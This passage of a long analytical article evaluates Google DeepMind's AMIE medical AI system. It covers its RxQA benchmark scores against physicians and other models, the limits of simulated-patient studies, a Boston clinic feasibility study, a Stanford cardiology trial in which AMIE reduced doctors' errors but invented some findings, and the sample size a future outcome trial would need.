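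These figures also support the authors' best reply, that the pharmacists had revised the questions and chosen the answers independently. The test no longer simply reproduced Gemini's answers. The authors also pointed out that the long questions were produced in several steps, but this offers little protection because Gemini carried out all of them.

Their last reply was that models from other companies did well. DeepSeek-V3, o3 and GPT-5 all beat plain Gemini 1.5 Flash. This is weak evidence in the closed-book test, because the researchers had chosen questions that Gemini 1.5 Flash got wrong. Comparing GPT-5 with a newer Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is more informative. The two scored within two points of each other on the OpenFDA questions, with and without labels, so the test doesn't appear to favour Google's models over OpenAI's.

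The test could still favor language models in general over physicians. A model drafted every question and its wrong options, and its style may make the questions easier for other models than for doctors. The authors said that legal considerations prevented them from using competitors' models to write questions. They tried the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro but noticed little difference. Questions written entirely by pharmacists would be a better check, because they would show whether AMIE's lead over physicians depends on machine-written questions.

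Wu accepted the replies and inspected the OpenFDA half, which the researchers have made public. Licensing restrictions prevent Google from sharing the BNF half, but other researchers can ask the BNF for it.

### How other models did

The same restrictions kept the researchers from testing other companies' models on the BNF questions, so the full comparison covers only the OpenFDA half. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

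| Test-taker | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 48.3 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.1 | 69.0 |
| AMIE (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 59.0 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| AMIE (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| o3 | 70.1 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.7 | 76.3 |

With labels, GPT-5 and the version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro got the same score, and o3 scored slightly higher. That version of AMIE beat plain Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.6 points, or about five questions out of 300, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As in the ablation, AMIE's additions helped the older model more than the newer one.

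The third referee called these results "striking" and complained that the main text ignored them. Liévin and colleagues then added a passage to the discussion that describes newer general models as "largely comparable" with the original AMIE. That is reasonable for the open-book scores, where GPT-5 led by about four points, but less so for the closed-book scores, where it led by nearly 13. Some of the closed-book lead comes from the selection rule, which penalised AMIE's base model, but the article doesn't mention this.

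The Nature study defends AMIE on the ground that it finds its own information, which is closer to clinical work than being given the right drug label. On this test, however, having the label hardly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which was 73.1% from memory and 74.7% with the label. A clinic would still need a system that can look things up, because drug information changes and a doctor needs a source to check.

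Everyone did worse on the BNF half. The researchers expected this because the BNF questions cover more unfamiliar drugs. But even with the labels supplied, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 62.2%, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the lower scores.

### Later scores and the answer key

In April 2026, Google DeepMind presented AI co-clinician, a newer research system meant to work with patients under a doctor's supervision. The laboratory's *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (2026) reports testing it on the OpenFDA half of RxQA. It scored 73.3%, against 72.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. The difference is two questions. The article describes RxQA as having 600 questions, but the physicians' scores it gives for comparison, 61.3% and 48.3%, are for the OpenFDA half.

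Neither newer system scored higher than the best 2025 models had with the labels supplied. The newer systems may have had to find the information themselves, which is harder, but AMIE had done that without an obvious loss. On the OpenFDA half, every AI system in these comparisons had a best score between about 72% and 77%, except plain Gemini 1.5 Flash, which reached 69.0%, even though the models improved a great deal over the same period.

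Google DeepMind also asked the questions without the answer options, arguing that this is how clinicians' questions arise in practice. AI co-clinician then received a quality score of 95.0%, and GPT-5.4 received 90.9%. A quality score isn't a percentage of correct answers, so the 95.0% doesn't directly contradict the 73.3%. Still, it would be surprising if a system gave such good open-ended answers without knowing the answer to a quarter of the questions.

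A likely explanation is that some questions have a wrong answer in the key or more than one defensible option, as the bee sting question may. Only one pharmacist set the answer to each question, and the researchers acknowledge that pharmacists may have differed considerably. Other pharmacists could check this by answering the public questions that several leading models get wrong in the same way. If they often agree with the models, the physicians' scores are probably too low as well, since some of the physicians' correct answers may have been marked wrong.

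## From simulated patients to real care

Actors don't get better or worse, so AMIE's scores are only indirect evidence of what it would do for patients. To conclude from the scores that AMIE would improve care, one has to assume that actors behave enough like patients, that plans specialists rate highly make people healthier, that a text chat is close enough to a clinic visit, and that somebody would catch AMIE's errors. Liévin and colleagues don't claim that it would improve care. They describe their work as "an art-of-the-possible demonstration" and call for studies with real patients. A few such studies now exist, and they support some of these assumptions better than others.

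### Whether actors can stand in for patients

The actors had scripts, answered clearly and mostly kept to one main problem. Catherine Pope, a medical sociologist at the University of Oxford, thought this was some distance from the "messy, complex, human world of everyday healthcare". Science Media Centre Spain published her comment with other expert reactions in *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). In the same article, Midhun Parakkal Unni of the University of Sheffield pointed out that machine learning systems generally have trouble with situations unlike those in their training. He also criticised the use of language models as patients. This second criticism applies to MIRA, the other medical system in *Nature* that day, but not to AMIE's comparison with the physicians, in which people played every patient.

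An Oxford experiment shows how much the user can matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models help people without medical training. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the researchers first gave three models written scenarios about ten medical conditions and recorded how well each identified the problem and advised what to do. They then gave the scenarios to almost 1,300 volunteers, some of whom could ask one of the same models for help. The volunteers who had a chatbot did worse than the chatbots had done alone.

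The three models (GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3) are old by now, and the result applies only partly to AMIE. AMIE had to get its information through conversation, and its prompts made it ask for whatever was missing, whereas someone using a general chatbot often has to decide what to mention. But AMIE's patients were trained actors, and ordinary people would probably have given it less information. Google Research's *SymptomAI* makes the same general point, that existing evaluations don't capture how everyday patients report their symptoms. It reports a randomised experiment in which 13,917 people each talked to one of several experimental agents, though the experiment covered symptoms and diagnosis, not management.

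AMIE has since interviewed real patients and taken their histories well. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had it chat with 100 people before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Physicians later rated 98 of the transcripts and found few faults with the history-taking. They marked the family history as inadequate in four cases, past illnesses in two and medicines in one.

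The real patients still differed from actors, who bring up an unexpected problem only if the scenario's writer has thought of it. Two more people had to leave the study during the chat because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their records. One problem concerned pregnancy and the other mental health, and the study excluded both.

The patients also tended to rate AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or seemed honest and trustworthy. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings may reflect a basic limitation of simulated consultations. That seems likely at least for confidentiality, since actors aren't sharing their own medical information.

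The clinic study is decent evidence that AMIE can take a history from a cooperative patient. But each patient chatted with AMIE only once, so the study provides no evidence about later visits. By then, a real patient may have stopped taking the tablets, seen another doctor or decided not to come back.

### From a good plan to better health

A specialist's rating is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for patients' health. Surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed likely to save lives. In a large trial, however, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

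The ratings in the AMIE study could also mislead because a good plan doesn't always help the patient. Even if the plan for the woman with a blood pressure of 152 over 94 has the right drug at the right dose, she benefits only if she hears the plan, collects the tablets, keeps taking them, and gets help if her ankles swell. The specialists graded a form that patients never saw, and in the chat with Oluwassen, the accountant with arthritis, AMIE left out the dose and weekly schedule of her methotrexate.

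The main argument in AMIE's favor is that its plans followed guidelines, which draw on trials that did measure patients' health. If trials have shown that a drug prevents strokes, a plan that prescribes it correctly doesn't need a new trial to show that the drug works. The argument is weaker for patients with several diseases, because a trial of one treatment may have excluded them.

Alfonso Valencia, director of life sciences at the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, doubted that AMIE's closer adherence to guidelines would always be an advantage. He thought real care often depends just as much on flexibility and adapting to the individual. The scores can't be used to judge whether he is right, because the reference plans agreed with the guidelines. Evidence about guidelines also doesn't cover what happens between writing a plan and carrying it out, where AMIE and a physician might differ most.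 A patient may be more willing to take a drug if a doctor she has known for ten years recommends it, or may find it easier to tell a chatbot that she has stopped taking it.

### What a text chat leaves out

AMIE and the physicians in the study could not press on a sore abdomen, listen to a chest or look through years of records, as a family doctor can. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that even remote consultations generally use sound or video.

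How much this matters depends on the disease. The woman with high blood pressure can measure it at home and type in the numbers, and her blood tests would arrive in writing anyway. Much of managing a long-term illness is like this, which is the best argument for testing disease management by text. But a doctor would want to feel which of Oluwassen's joints were swollen and check them again after treatment.

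The study also left out ordering software and pharmacists' checks, which could well catch a wrong dose. But they can't alert AMIE to an operation the patient forgot to mention or a lump nobody has felt.

Text chat also excludes some patients. The Boston clinic study required a laptop or desktop computer because the supervising physician had to see the patient's screen. Even so, about 7% of those who enrolled couldn't finish because of problems with their devices. The supervisors noticed that chats with older patients often took a long time because these patients typed slowly and had long lists of medicines and complicated histories. These are often the people who most need someone to manage their illnesses over several visits.

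### Who would catch the errors

AMIE's mistakes in the simulation harmed nobody, so the researchers didn't need anyone to catch them. In a clinic, someone would have to catch errors in AMIE's advice before the patient acted on it, including those caused by hidden errors in its reasoning.

Patients can't be expected to do this, since Brodeur and colleagues cite research showing that people often can't tell adequate medical advice from inadequate advice. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, expects doctors to work alongside such systems and remain responsible for oversight and final decisions. Most proposals for using medical AI take this form, which is much safer than leaving AMIE to work alone.

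But doctors can only catch mistakes that they read and recognise. In the Boston study, the physicians who saw the patients reported having no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit in 16 of the 60 questionnaires they returned. Staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it, so better software would probably fix much of this problem. Reading the material isn't always enough, though. The panel that graded AMIE's plans for John had no patients waiting, yet it passed the plans despite their mistaken advice about gluten.

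Some of the supervising physicians in Boston warned that doctors might rely too heavily on AMIE or become attached to the first diagnosis it suggested. This could lead a doctor who would have reached the right diagnosis alone to the wrong one.

A fairer standard is whether a doctor makes fewer errors with AMIE than alone, since doctors also miss their own mistakes. The study with simulated patients didn't test this, because its physicians never used AMIE's plans.

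### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*The Lancet* published the Boston study in October 2026, as announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Brodeur and colleagues had described it in detail in a preprint in March. The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital.

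After clinic staff had ruled out emergencies, patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. AMIE asked about their complaint, then told them about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. Of the 114 people who started, 100 finished the chat, and 98 of them attended their appointment. Because every patient used AMIE, the study can't show whether the appointments went better than they would have without it.

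The system also differed from the one in the *Nature* study. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro without special medical training, and the researchers switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because replies took too long. Omitting that training fits the ablation results, but it means that no real patient in this study used the version of AMIE that the specialists had graded.

#### Safety

A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had to stop it if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if AMIE caused the patient serious distress, if its advice could be harmful, or if the patient asked to stop. No physician had to stop a chat for any of these reasons.

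This is reassuring, but 100 chats can't rule out uncommon dangers. If 3% of chats called for a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 3%, or 30 dangerous chats per 1,000 patients. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them more cooperative.

According to the preprint, the supervisors stepped in three times to add or correct something. One asked further questions to rule out a possible emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE for saying a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the *Lancet* version, reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats.

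Two of the three remarks in the preprint concerned emergencies. AMIE's plan for Gurmeet, the man with a suspected tumour, had a similar gap, since it didn't say at what blood pressure he should go to hospital. That was an older version of AMIE and these are only a few cases, but they suggest that anyone supervising it should pay special attention to its emergency advice.

#### The plans

The safety result applies to the conversations. AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, but the researchers hid these plans from the patients and their doctors and used them only for comparison. Three physicians rated AMIE's plan and the treating clinician's plan in each case without being told which was which.

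| Quality | Result | P value |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | No significant difference | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | No significant difference | 0.1 |
| Safety of the plan | No significant difference | 1.0 |
| Practicality of the plan | Clinicians better | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | Clinicians better | 0.004 |

*Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the clinicians kept their lead in practicality and cost-effectiveness in the peer-reviewed version. Yesil's conclusion that human doctors "still write better treatment plans" is too strong, because the raters found no clear difference in appropriateness or safety. That result doesn't show that the plans were equally safe, since a study of 98 patients could easily miss a small difference.

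The clinicians had much more information than AMIE, which worked from a chat. They could examine the patient and read the medical records, and in most cases they also had AMIE's transcript. In 57% of the cases where they had read it, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Given the clinicians' advantages, the similar ratings for appropriateness are a respectable result for AMIE.

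Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE's lack of information probably explains its lower ratings for practicality and cost. A doctor who has examined a patient can rule out several diseases on the spot, while AMIE has to order tests for them. The clinicians' knowledge of the local health system may also have helped them write practical plans. The *Nature* study's rubric left out such knowledge, and none of the study's 15 measures of plan quality directly assessed practicality or cost.

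Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued that readers should judge the *Nature* results against this earlier finding from real patients, and complained that the new paper "goes back to a fully simulated setting". Although the paper was published later, its simulated study took place in November 2024, before the clinic study began. Xing's main point still holds, because the clinic's results were public three months before the *Nature* article came out, and including them would have made the article's discussion of AMIE's strengths more balanced.

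AMIE's large lead in appropriateness in the simulation did not appear in the clinic. It's hard to say why, because the base model, the patients and the doctors all changed. One likely reason is that the doctors were working in their usual way instead of typing to a patient they couldn't see. Another is that the researchers used Gemini to put both sides' plans into the same format before the raters saw them, so AMIE gained less from its tidy layout. The raters also didn't grade preciseness, where AMIE had its largest lead in the simulation.

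The researchers also asked the raters to guess which plan was AMIE's, a check that the *Nature* article doesn't mention. The raters made a guess in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, which Brodeur and colleagues present as a sign that the blinding worked. But if they guessed in only 84% of cases, about 70% of their guesses were correct:

0.59 / 0.84 ≈ 0.70

Random guesses would have been right half the time, so the raters could often recognise AMIE's work even after the reformatting. They had probably found it even easier to recognise in the *Nature* study, which involved no reformatting.

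The title of Google's announcement suggests that AI could improve relationships between patients and physicians. The preprint's evidence for this came mainly from interviews with 20 patients and the ten clinicians who saw the most patients in the study. These clinicians said that patients arrived better prepared, which left more time for counselling and decisions. Their impressions are encouraging, but there was no comparison group to check them against.

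### Helping cardiologists with real cases

A trial from Stanford University comes closer to testing whether doctors make fewer errors with AMIE. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) used the records of 107 real patients with a suspected inherited heart disease. Two of the nine participating general cardiologists assessed each case, and the researchers randomly chose which of the two could use AMIE. Subspecialists in these diseases then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

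The subspecialists preferred the assessment written with AMIE in 50 cases and the one written without it in 35, and had no preference in 22. More importantly, they found clinically significant errors in 14 of the assessments written with AMIE, compared with 26 of those written without it, and missing content in 19, compared with 40. The cardiologists said that AMIE saved them time in about half the cases and slowed them down in about a fifth.

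This is the best evidence so far that AMIE can help a doctor make fewer mistakes, because the cases were real and the researchers assigned the help at random. The trial still relied on graders' opinions, and their comments suggest they often preferred the AMIE-assisted assessments for being more complete. With only nine cardiologists, individual habits could also have affected the result.

The cardiologists reported that in seven cases AMIE had invented something likely to matter clinically. This count includes only the inventions they noticed. AMIE once described abnormal muscle strands in a patient's heart that the reports did not mention, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. AMIE had only written reports, but the cardiologists could check its claims against the original scans. A family doctor might not be as well placed to check them.

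In another error, AMIE compared two measurements of how much blood a patient's heart pumped with each beat, and concluded that one must be wrong because they disagreed. Both were right, as the patient had received treatment between the two tests, but AMIE didn't have the dates. In the *Nature* study, AMIE was given clear information about what had happened between visits. Real records often lack this information, so a system that manages patients over months will need reliable dates.

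The trial used past cases, so none of the assessments affected a patient's treatment. It also didn't test whether AMIE could manage these patients by itself.

### Video consultations and hospital records

Google has also started to move AMIE beyond text. In August 2026, Palepu (2026) announced a study of live video consultations, again in simulated settings, in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*. Video addresses part of the objection to text chat, because it could let AMIE hear a patient's breathlessness or see how the patient moves. But actors can imitate only some signs of illness, such as a limp or a wince, and can't produce a swollen joint or a yellow tinge in the eyes. A test with simulated patients can show that AMIE responds to what it sees and hears, but it can't fully show whether AMIE would recognise disease in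 a real patient.

MIRA was tested differently, inside a simulated hospital records system where it ordered tests and prescribed treatment. On cases from real emergency department records, it made the right diagnosis nearly 88% of the time, compared with 78% for a panel of physicians, according to Science Media Centre Spain. Xing pointed out that MIRA also ordered about twice as many blood tests as the physicians, which could explain some of its advantage.

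### The nationwide study and the missing outcome

Google is now running a larger study with Included Health, an American virtual care company. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes it as a nationwide randomised study. The researchers plan to compare care that uses AI with standard practice, and patients have to consent. Schaekermann wrote in June 2026 that Google had launched the study, and in August, Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* called it "ongoing". Google has not yet reported results.

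The randomisation would fix the main weakness of the Boston study, which had no comparison group. It would also let the researchers measure whether patients recover sooner or need fewer repeat visits. How much they learn about managing long-term disease will depend on whether the study includes patients who have it and how long it follows them.

None of the completed studies measured patients' health over months of AI-managed care, and no patient in them took a drug because AMIE's plan recommended it. The *Nature* study used actors, who had no disease to treat. In Boston, the researchers checked patients' records after eight weeks, but only to establish the correct diagnosis, and no one received AMIE's management plans. The Stanford trial and the MIRA study used past cases, and the video study used simulated patients.

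High blood pressure would be a good place to start, because it is common and easy to measure. Researchers could randomly assign patients to ordinary care or to care in which AMIE writes the plans and a doctor approves them. After six months, they could count how many in each group had their blood pressure under control.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than any of the studies of AMIE's plans so far. Suppose 60% of patients reach their target under ordinary care, and the researchers want to show that AMIE's patients do no more than five percentage points worse. If the two kinds of care are in fact equally good, the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing this is about:

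7.85 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 1,500

(The 7.85 comes from that 80% chance and the usual 95% confidence interval.) The researchers would also need to count falls, kidney damage and hospital admissions, since a plan can lower blood pressure and still harm the patient. These events are less common, so ruling out a small increase in them might require several thousand more patients.
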